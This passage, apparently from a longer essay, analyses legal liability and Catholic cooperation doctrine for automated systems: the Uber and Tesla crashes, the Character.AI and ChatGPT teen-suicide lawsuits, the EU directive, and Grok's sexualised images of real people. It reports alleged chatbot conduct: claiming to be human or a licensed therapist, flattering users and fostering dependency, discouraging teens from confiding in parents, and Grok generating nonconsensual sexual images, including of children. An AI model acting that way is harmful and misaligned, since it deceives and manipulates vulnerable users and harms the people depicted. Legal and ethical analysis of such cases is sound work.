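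In September 2020 Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the Superior Court of Arizona's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years. The order also required her to repay the victims' economic losses but did not set an amount. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019), so no jury ever compared Vasquez's conduct with Uber's.

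Polk's silence leaves it unclear why Vasquez and Uber were treated differently. Vasquez was certainly easier to prosecute, because phone records and video showed one person doing one forbidden thing at the decisive moment. Uber's failings came from decisions by many people, and the NTSB thought at least one of those decisions, the pause before braking, might be technically reasonable.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with the press coverage that followed, and gave a name to people in Vasquez's position. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is the human operator who takes the moral and legal blame when a complex system fails, and so protects the system. The conference organisation EPIC, which hosted a talk by Elish, adds that this can happen by accident or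 by design.

This describes the outcome in Tempe well. Uber's engineers had made the driver the main safeguard in an emergency, and when that safeguard failed, only the driver faced charges. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street-safety advocates had the same worry and criticised the charges as too narrow. One of Vasquez's lawyers told the court that the state government, Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg all bore some responsibility.

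But a person can be a crumple zone and still deserve blame. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times, knew the rule against phones and was watching television at the wheel, which Arizona law forbids. Uber also faced consequences, since the governor suspended its testing in Arizona and it closed its Tempe operation. The stronger complaint is that Vasquez took all the criminal blame for a death to which Uber's managers and engineers had also contributed.

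### How a negligence claim works

If Herzberg's family had taken Uber to trial instead of settling, their lawyers would have had to prove each step of a negligence claim. They could easily have shown the first, that Uber owed a duty of care to people on the road. To show a breach, they would have compared Uber with a reasonably careful company testing the same technology. They might have argued that such a company would have kept the second driver or looked at its own recordings.

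They would then have had to show factual cause, meaning that Herzberg would probably have lived if Uber had taken that care. A second person in the car might have told Vasquez to put the phone away, or seen Herzberg. Uber could have replied, correctly, that an attentive driver would have been enough, but this would not have been a complete answer, because a death can have several factual causes.

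The next step is legal cause. Courts word the test in various ways, but they commonly ask whether the harm was of the kind that made the conduct careless. Letting a test car's driver go unsupervised is careless because the car may hit someone, so Herzberg's death easily meets the test. If lightning had struck a witness who stayed to talk to the police, the crash would be a factual cause of that injury, since the witness would otherwise have gone home, but no court would make Uber pay for it. Finally, the family would have had to prove their losses.

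When a jury finds more than one party at fault, it usually has to apply comparative fault, giving each party, including a careless victim, a percentage of the blame that together add up to 100. Suppose, with invented figures, that a jury had valued the loss at $10 million and assigned 50% to Uber, 30% to Vasquez and 20% to Herzberg. The family would have lost Herzberg's 20% and been entitled to $8 million. Uber would probably have owed all of it, including Vasquez's share, because employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work. Jurors have no formula for choosing the percentages. They consider how far each party fell short and how much that contributed to the harm, and two juries could easily reach different figures.

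### The verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, where Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured. McGee admitted that the phone had distracted him.

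Angulo and the family of Benavides sued Tesla in federal court in Miami, arguing that the car's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. Neither claim requires proof of carelessness, although Florida juries compare such claims with a driver's negligence when dividing fault. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that the plaintiffs said were missing. One would have blocked Autopilot on roads like the one where McGee crashed, another would have used a camera to check that he was watching the road, and the third would have braked for obstacles outside the car's lane.

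The plaintiffs also criticized Tesla's marketing. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that the company's choice of the name "Autopilot" showed it was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. The jury also heard public claims about the system by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Tesla later objected that this evidence was unfair, but the judge disagreed.

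In the Chamber's brief, business groups reply that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the missing features were not standard. They add that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for hazards that aren't there, and that drivers need no warning about the obvious danger of not looking at the road. They stress that McGee was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator.

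The accelerator is their best point because it casts doubt on whether better automatic braking would have helped, but it is weaker against the other two features. If Autopilot had refused to work on that road, or had reacted when McGee looked away, he might never have felt free to bend down. The NTSB had also called for better driver monitoring before this crash. After a fatal Autopilot crash at Williston, Florida, in 2016, it asked six manufacturers to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged.

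In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensation due from Tesla as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, or $42.6 million together. Since this is 33% of the whole, the jury must have valued the losses at about $129 million:

- Tesla's share: $129.1 million × 0.33 = $42.6 million
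- McGee's share: $129.1 million × 0.67 = $86.5 million
- Tesla's total with punitive damages: $42.6 million + $200 million = $242.6 million

Tesla does not owe McGee's share, because Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, the rule that let victims collect the whole sum from either party. The jury found McGee twice as responsible for the crash as Tesla, but it awarded punitive damages only against Tesla. It did not divide these damages, because they are meant to punish a defendant, not to compensate victims. They make up more than four fifths of what Tesla owes.

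Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief asking the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive award to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

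Whether that request would lower the award depends on which compensation is counted. Three times Tesla's own share is about $128 million, which would reduce its total bill to about $170 million. Three times the victims' whole loss is $387 million, and the award is already well below that. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

### Two meanings of "proximate"

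Lawyers and Catholic moralists use the word "proximate" differently. In court, a cause is proximate if it passes the test for legal cause, which it either does or does not. Proximity is a matter of degree in the doctrine of cooperation, where it describes how close a person's help is to someone else's wrong act.

Moral proximity and legal causation can each exist without the other. The engineers who designed Autopilot worked far from Key Largo, and Tesla had sold the car for ordinary driving. Their contribution was remote in the moralists' sense, like a shopkeeper's sale of a ladder to a customer whose plans he does not know. Yet to hold Tesla liable, the jury had to find that its product was a legal cause of the harm. It could do so because a distracted driver was exactly the danger that the missing safeguards were meant to reduce.

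The lookout from the ladder story is the reverse case. If nobody comes by all night, his help is still proximate cooperation, because he stood guard during the crime. But the crime would have happened the same way without him, so a court that required factual cause could not hold him liable for the damage on that ground alone.

A moralist could therefore call Tesla's part remote without contradicting the jury. In the scholastic sense, remote help needs less justification, whereas in law a defendant whose conduct is too remote is not liable.

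### Whether Tesla had a wrongdoer to help

By Liguori's test, Tesla can be a cooperator only if McGee did wrong. If the wrong is the killing, McGee is not a principal wrongdoer in Liguori's sense, because he wanted his phone and had no bad will towards the couple on the shoulder for Tesla to share. There is then nothing for Tesla to cooperate with, as in the boiler accident.

But one can also say that McGee's wrong was choosing to take his eyes off the road at 62 miles per hour, which would have been wrong even if the shoulder had been empty. This description fits Tempe even better, because Vasquez kept the television show running for the whole trip, against her employer's rules. On this description, Uber's supervisors look like the watchman in the ladder story.

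If inattentive driving is the wrong, Tesla's cooperation in it was material on both main readings of the doctrine. On Grisez's reading, Tesla's cooperation would be formal only if it intended the inattention, but its plans would have worked just as well if every driver had kept watching. On Flannery's, cooperation is material if the help makes sense apart from the wrong, and help with steering and speed is useful to attentive drivers.

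The last step is to weigh the reasons, and here the plaintiffs' three features matter again. Comfort and safety for careful drivers are good reasons to sell driver assistance, but much weaker reasons to sell it without safeguards that would have made inattention harder. This assumes those safeguards were practical in 2019, which the Chamber disputes. Grisez argues that a helper has more reason to refuse when refusing would prevent the wrong. His point can be adapted to a supplier who could reduce the wrong while continuing to supply the product.

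This way of applying the doctrine has a drawback. McGee would have been just as inattentive on an empty road, so Benavides's death matters to the judgement only as a risk that made his inattention serious. A jury calculating compensation, however, is concerned entirely with her death and Angulo's injuries.

The marketing is harder to classify. Selling a car supplies a tool, but advertising can change what a driver thinks it is safe to do, which brings it closer to "counsel" in Aquinas's list of ways to share in a theft. Aquinas's rule for advisers would then require evidence that McGee bent down partly because of what he had heard about Autopilot. His foot on the accelerator and Tesla's warnings that drivers must stay alert count against that explanation.

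It is also hard to say that Tesla counseled McGee's wrongdoing, because the company is accused of giving drivers a false idea of what the car could do, not of advising them to look for their phones. If McGee fully believed that idea, he made an honest mistake and was hardly a wrongdoer for Tesla to counsel. Tesla would then be guilty of its own deception, and McGee would be among the people it wronged. If he did not believe it at all, the marketing did not affect what he did.

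Counsel best fits a driver between these extremes, who knows that he ought to watch the road but has heard enough praise of the car to think that a few seconds won't matter. Even then, the marketing is perhaps closer to flattery, which is also on Aquinas's list. It praised the car without telling the driver to look away, just as the friend praised the master's daring without telling him to climb the ladder.

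## Chatbots and the deaths of young users: the Character.AI and OpenAI lawsuits

In most lawsuits over chatbots, the person harmed was the user, not a bystander like the people killed in Tempe and Key Largo. Families allege that the harm came largely through conversation. Two of the best-known suits concern teenagers who died by suicide, Sewell Setzer III in Florida and Adam Raine in California. Neither case has produced a verdict, and most of what the public knows about the companies' conduct comes from the families' allegations.

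### A character app and a fourteen-year-old

Character.AI is an app for chatting with artificial characters, such as fictional heroes, celebrities and job interviewers. Sewell began using it in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and up. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he was addicted within a couple of months. He quit the school basketball team, spent more time alone in his bedroom, and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. He also talked to a character described as a licensed therapist. The real therapist his parents consulted did not know about the app and blamed social media. Sewell died in February 2024.

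Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as well as Google. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents her, she alleges that the defendants recklessly designed the app and intentionally marketed it to children, and that Sewell's death was the predictable result.

The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a judge must assume that the alleged facts are true and decide only whether they could support the legal claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia, partly because the app had interacted with her son and not with her.

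### What counts as a defect in a chatbot

A product has a design defect when it is too dangerous even if the maker built it exactly as planned. Depending on the state, a court asks whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of the design outweigh its benefits, often by comparing it with a safer design the maker could have used. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff alleges that the maker did not tell people about dangers they would not have recognised themselves.

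Under strict liability, which needs no proof of carelessness, both claims require a product, and Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. In one case, a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son, and the court rejected her claim because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas. Courts disagree about social media. Conway drew on a Florida case against the ride company Lyft, in which a person hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the driver's app was distracting. The judge treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how it worked, not any idea it expressed.

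Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's complaint. Garcia objected to what the characters wrote, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. She also objected that the company did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent content, and programmed the characters to use human mannerisms. Conway ruled that the app is a product so far as the claims rest on alleged design defects like these, and reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of them.

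The line between design and expression is easy to draw for an age check and much harder for the characters' mannerisms. The characters hesitate, write "Uhm", and often insist that they are real people. Programmers can choose such features, but most of them reach the user as words. If a company trains a model to be affectionate, each affectionate sentence is both expression and a result of the model's design. No court would call a novelist's tone a design defect, and a chatbot company can argue that its characters' tone deserves the same treatment. Garcia's side could answer that a novelist does not spend ten months adjusting the tone to one child's replies.

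For the warning claim, Garcia also had to connect the missing warning to her son's death. The defendants argued that she needed to allege a habit of reading warnings or restricting her son's use of technology. Conway found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept him off the app if she had known the dangers. At trial, the company could still have tried to show that she would not have read a warning or already knew the risks, either of which would defeat such a claim in Florida.

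The negligence claim required a duty of care, and Florida law normally imposes a duty to prevent a suicide only on someone who has taken custody of the person, as a hospital does. Conway relied on a more general rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take precautions.

### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech barred every claim, because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller rely on the rights of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the characters' output was speech.

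The company had compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, both of which have constitutional protection. Conway replied that it had to explain how chatbots resemble these media in the ways that earned them protection, such as communicating ideas. She also cited an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

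The free-speech organisation FIRE calls Conway's analysis cursory and points out in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The objection is strong against complaints about content. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain Stoic philosophy wants ideas, and if only words with a human author counted as speech, a government could censor the answer. The objection is weaker against complaints about the missing age check, because a court could treat every message as protected speech and still ask whether the company should have found out that it was talking to a child. Conway did not rule out that chatbot output is speech, and the parties settled before an appeal court reviewed her reasoning.

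### Google as the maker of a part and as an accomplice

Shazeer and De Freitas built a conversational model called LaMDA while they were engineers at Google. According to Garcia's complaint, they wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much into such a model's text. The two men left that November and founded Character Technologies. In May 2023 Google began to supply the company with cloud computing and specialised chips in return for a note that Google could convert into shares. In August 2024 Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

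Garcia argued that Google had made a component of the app. In Florida, the maker of a component is liable for harm from the finished product if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker was substantially involved in fitting it into the product's design and this made the product defective. Conway held that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology like LaMDA's, which Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own intellectual property and models, as well as computing without which the app could not have existed. An earlier court had cleared a company that designed car seats with the carmaker, since most components have to suit the product they go into, but Conway thought Google's alleged involvement went further.

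Google's spokesperson told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). If the evidence had supported this, Garcia's case against Google would have depended on the rented computing, which seems a weak basis for liability. Chips don't cause a character to claim to be human, and a cloud company, like the one in the boiler case, has little control over what its customer's model writes. A language model built at Google would be a much stronger basis, because the humanlike conversation that Garcia called a defect would have come from it.

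She also accused Google of aiding and abetting. This claim requires a plaintiff to show that someone else committed a wrong and that the defendant actually knew of it and substantially helped. It is not enough that the defendant should have known or recklessly failed to find out. To decide whether the help was substantial, courts consider how serious the wrong was, how much the defendant helped and for how long, whether the defendant was present, how close the defendant was to the wrongdoer, and the defendant's state of mind.

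These factors come from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a case about a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. The burglar's partner had kept the accounts and typed the letters for his trade in stolen goods. The court held her liable for the killing, although she had not planned it or known it would happen, because violence was a foreseeable result of the burglaries she helped with.

The Supreme Court limited this kind of liability in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, whose platforms the group used for recruitment. The companies knew in general that the group was there but gave it no special treatment, and their algorithms matched its videos with interested users as they did all other content. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They described aiding and abetting as conscious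 and culpable participation in another's wrong, and said that more knowledge can make up for less help, and vice versa.

Conway distinguished Google from Twitter because Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies and did not offer them to the general public. She also thought that Google's internal research into LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that it knew the app was defective. This second point looks weaker, because Google's staff may have known that an earlier model could mislead people without knowing what another company's app was doing to teenagers two years later. But at this stage Garcia needed only a plausible inference.

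An abettor can be liable without wanting the wrong to succeed, so this form of liability covers much of what moralists call material cooperation. Google's plans for the partnership would have worked just as well if no child had come to harm, so on Grisez's reading its help was material. It was probably material on Flannery's reading too, since chips for running a chatbot app have a purpose apart from any harm the app does. If the burglar's partner was counting on the proceeds, she cooperated formally in the burglaries but not in the killing. The court still held her liable for the killing.

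The factors from *Halberstam* roughly match Liguori's concern with the gravity of the wrong and the closeness of the help, but they have no obvious place for the helper's reason for helping. A good business reason for supplying the chips would hardly have protected Google from liability once Garcia had proved knowledge and substantial help. Formal cooperation is also wider than abetting because a person who gives a thief trivial help, hoping that the theft succeeds, shares fully in the bad will, even if the help is too slight to count in court.

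In January 2026, before any of these claims reached a jury, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The terms were not published. Stan (2026) argues in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that AI companies have fewer defences than social-media companies had. That may be right, but the settlement is poor evidence for it, because companies also settle cases they expect to win if a trial would be costly or embarrassing.

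### Raine v. OpenAI and the terms of use

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August, claiming design defects, failure to warn and negligence. They say that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. In their account, OpenAI had made the underlying model, GPT-4o, agreeable and humanlike in order to keep people talking, and had cut short its safety testing to release it ahead of a rival. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged hundreds of Adam's messages about self-harm and that nobody intervened. (Whether such a flag obliges a company to alert anyone outside is a question that the Tumbler Ridge shooting later raised.)

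OpenAI's reply, filed in November 2025, relied heavily on its terms of use, which prohibited people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibited anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it. The company argued that if anything about ChatGPT had contributed to his death, the cause was his misuse of it.

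The terms of use are the weakest part of this defence. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, and Garcia did so on Sewell's behalf. Courts also generally expect manufacturers to design for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a 16-year-old will ignore an age rule. The referrals to help are a better argument because they show a safeguard operating, but the family can answer that the chatbot then continued the conversation.

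The causation argument is harder to answer. The Raines have to show that Adam would probably have lived if OpenAI had designed ChatGPT differently or warned people about it. An earlier illness does not rule this out, since a product can make an illness worse, but the evidence will be mostly chat logs and experts' opinions about his state of mind. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free act that broke the chain of legal causation between a defendant's fault and a death. Many now ask whether suicide was among the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless. Under that test, a company that scans messages for signs of self-harm can hardly argue that self-harm was unforeseeable, though it can still argue that no practical safeguard would have saved this user.

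In January 2026 a San Francisco judge placed Raine and the other early suits under joint management. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, but Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* counts 12. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' leadership team was approved only in August. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 suits by 1 December and that OpenAI was arguing that ChatGPT is a service.

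### The state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had sued in June, and in September a federal judge sent its case back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

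The main accusation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. The article's examples include the age ratings of 12 and 13 that OpenAI claimed for its app and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents or friends, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for teenagers, requires a parent's permission for users under 18, and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

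State consumer-protection suits avoid some of the obstacles the families face. A state that sues over deceptive marketing does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, and consumer-protection laws usually cover services as well as products. But if OpenAI loses such a suit, it may owe penalties to the state without owing the Raines anything.

### The revised EU directive

In the European Union, the dispute over products and services will soon lose most of its importance. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market or into service after that date.

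The directive's definition of a product includes software, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, so a chatbot in a browser would count. The directive excludes information, and its introductory text gives the contents of an e-book as an example. European judges may therefore still have to separate a chatbot's design from what it says, as Conway did.

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has one made and sells it under their own name. The directive's drafters made clear that this includes AI system providers. In the boiler case, the company that put its name on the chatbot would probably count as a manufacturer, and the developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component. Both would be jointly and severally liable to the lodger. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control also becomes its manufacturer.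 Free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

Claimants will still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. The company can try to rebut the presumption. Compensation can cover medically recognised psychological harm, and judges must consider the needs of the people for whom the product is intended.

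A European family in the Raines' position would therefore avoid the argument about services and have a better chance of seeing the company's internal tests. It would still have to persuade a court that the chatbot probably contributed to the death, and the court could reduce the compensation if the victim was partly at fault. The starting date may also cause disputes, because updates may change a chatbot released before December 2026 so much that it becomes a new product.

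### Whose wrong it is when the user is the victim

Liguori's test applies only where there is a principal wrongdoer. Catholic moralists traditionally judged suicide gravely wrong, and the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* condemns voluntary cooperation in it, so the test applied mechanically would make the dead teenager the principal wrongdoer and the company his helper. But under the *Catechism*, anguish or serious psychological disturbance can also diminish a person's responsibility. A 14-year-old in that condition may have had little or no bad will for anyone to share, and people who encouraged him would have wronged him whether or not he was to blame.

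The families' accusations also differ from the usual cases of cooperation, in which someone helps a person who has already decided to act. The families mainly allege that months of conversation with a chatbot helped bring the user to that decision. This is closer to "counsel" or "flattery" on Aquinas's list than to cooperation. But counsel requires a counsellor, like the friend who praised the master's daring and knew whom he was praising. Nobody at Character Technologies chose the words that Sewell read, and the characters have no will of their own.

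The doctrine works better if the developer is the principal wrongdoer. Garcia alleges that Character Technologies offered children a product it knew was dangerous for some of them, and let its characters pass as real people and licensed therapists. This would be a wrong against Sewell even if he had survived. Others could then have cooperated in that wrong. Garcia's lawyers arranged their case in much the same way, with Character Technologies as the primary violator and Google as its abettor. The app stores that carried the app would be more like the shopkeeper who sells ladders to everyone, at least until somebody told them what was wrong with the app.

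### A product built to hold attention

If the developer is the principal wrongdoer, its intentions matter more than its distance from the harm. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that the chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". In a related accusation, the states suing OpenAI say it used imitations of human emotion and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree with users) to increase engagement and build dependency.

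As with the police officers George and Jane, asking what would have made a company's plan fail helps show what the company intended. No company's plan depended on a user's death, which would lose it a customer. Every plan depended on users coming back, so the companies certainly intended to hold people's attention, which is not wrong in itself.

It is harder to tell whether a company intends its users to become dependent. Many people return to an app because they enjoy it, and a company can aim at that without wanting anyone to be unable to stop. But if a team found that a feature worked mainly on people who were trying to leave, and kept it for that reason, those users' difficulty in leaving would be part of its plan, just as the escort service was part of Christine's, even if the team disliked it. Anscombe would add that the team could not change this by telling itself that it only wanted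 people to have fun. Internal experiments and sales targets would be better evidence of intention than what executives say afterwards.

In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm to keep users engaged, and their lawyers began to speak of intentional misconduct instead of recklessness. Even if a jury accepted all of this, it would show that OpenAI intended longer conversations and accepted the danger to people like Adam, but not that it intended the danger in the scholastic sense.

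Some features may arise without anyone choosing them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and explained that it had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval can learn to flatter them. The first time this happens, the developer may have neither intended nor foreseen it. But a developer that recognises the problem and leaves it in place has accepted it as a side effect, even if the software has not changed.

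An accepted side effect needs a proportionate reason. OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. These are good reasons to let teenagers use ChatGPT, but they do much less to justify features that encourage emotional attachment, which homework help does not require. The average is also weak evidence about the few who talk to it for hours. Character.AI is a harder case, since lonely people may find real comfort in its characters, and that comfort comes from the same humanlike manner that Garcia called a defect. An age check, though, would have been only a small burden on lonely adults.

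A developer might also say that it never thought about the danger. It would then have neither intended nor accepted the harm, and its remaining fault would be failing to look for the danger, which a court would judge as negligence. Character Technologies' founders would find this hard to argue because, according to Garcia, they had seen Google refuse to release their earlier model on safety grounds before they built the app.

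## Grok's sexualised images of real people: when the user means harm and the tool carries it out

The principal wrongdoers are easy to identify in this case, unlike in the two car crashes or the chatbot deaths. At the end of 2025, users of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Grok replied in public with the altered pictures. Some users also asked it to add blood and bruises.

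xAI developed Grok, and X built a version of it into its platform, as the law firm CMS explains in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* xAI had bought X in March 2025, so Elon Musk controlled both the developer and the deployer.

### Counting the images

The published estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) puts Grok's output at more than 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated over eleven days from 29 December, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. With the help of AI, the CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled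 images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65% of the sample, which scales up to about three million sexualised images.

The CCDH also estimated that 23,000 images sexualised children. It based this estimate on about a hundred such images in its sample, so even if the researchers judged every age correctly, sampling error means the true figure could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But the true number could be lower than the estimate, and a sexualised image of a child does not always meet the legal definition of abuse material.

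The three million images may not all be abusive, because the CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented, as Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes. But the estimate also leaves out everything users made in Grok's separate app and website, where journalists found far more graphic material. The non-profit AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok around New Year and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, according to Computer Weekly. Whatever the exact share, making such images was one of the main uses of the image tool, and a company would not easily miss abuse that common.

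### What the companies and the authorities did

On 9 January X limited image requests to Grok's public account to paying subscribers, though others could still reach the tool by other routes. On 14 January the companies announced that they would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The separate app reportedly kept making such edits. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and of an American politician, on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports this finding and adds that SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, had put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million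 in a stock-market filing.

Most of the official inquiries are unfinished. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened one into X on 12 January. In October it narrowed the inquiry to X's duties on illegal content, and has made no findings so far, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Vergnolle was still awaiting the outcome on 3 December. Paris prosecutors searched X's offices in February and summoned Musk to a hearing in April, which he did not attend. Irish police had 244 investigations under way by March, about half of them into child sexual abuse material. Canada's privacy commissioner, however, found in June that Grok's image tool had broken the country's privacy law.

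Some of the people shown have sued. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, filed a claim in New York in January. In March three Tennessee teenagers alleged that a Grok user had turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse images. The British MP Jess Asato sued in June for misuse of private information. The city of Baltimore has also brought a consumer-protection suit. The plaintiffs' claims about the companies remain allegations.

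### A ladder that climbs by itself

The users are the principal wrongdoers. A man who asks for a picture of a colleague undressed, in a place where she and her friends can see it, has chosen both the victim and the injury. Some users no doubt thought of it as a joke, but they still intended to have the picture made without her consent, and that is the wrong. (People who altered photographs of themselves did nothing wrong to anyone.)

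xAI's role is harder to classify. A shopkeeper who sells a ladder to a burglar leaves him to commit the crime, but Grok's users only had to write a sentence, and the software then made the forbidden picture and published it.

Suppose a customer brings a photograph of a neighbour to a portrait studio and asks the retoucher to paint her naked and hang the result in the window. If the retoucher agrees, his work is part of the wrong act, as the bank clerk's is when he fills the robbers' bag. Moralists would call this immediate cooperation, and many would call the retoucher a wrongdoer in his own right.

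But nobody at xAI made the images by hand or, in most cases, read the requests. The company could compare Grok to a self-service photocopier in a shop, where the customer chooses what to copy and presses the button, and the shop only supplies the machine. The shop's help would then be mediate, though still proximate because the machine stands on its premises. X took a similar position in January, when it warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.

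The comparison with a photocopier fails because a photocopier copies everything alike, whereas Grok's replies depend on what the user asks for, and xAI decides which requests Grok refuses. The model also runs on computers xAI controls, and the pictures appeared under Grok's name. xAI is more like a studio owner who tells the staff to fill almost any order and never checks the orders. The owner doesn't paint the pictures, but the studio does, whereas a shop that sells a burglar a ladder doesn't carry out the burglary. So building the model looks like mediate cooperation, and running it as a service that makes such pictures on request looks like immediate cooperation.

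Cooperation requires a person to do something, and people at the company did so when they decided beforehand what its service would do and kept it running, although no one there acted at the moment the picture appeared. It is fair to hold people responsible for a standing decision so far as they could foresee its results. Users had been getting Grok to strip women in photographs since May 2025, and the press reported it then. In the first days of January, ministers and regulators in several countries complained publicly, and after that the company could not claim ignorance.

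If the help was immediate, probably none of the manualists would have excused it, because even those who allowed exceptions were thinking of losses such as money, not sexual humiliation. Grisez would instead ask what the company intended and what reasons it had.

### Carrying on after the warnings

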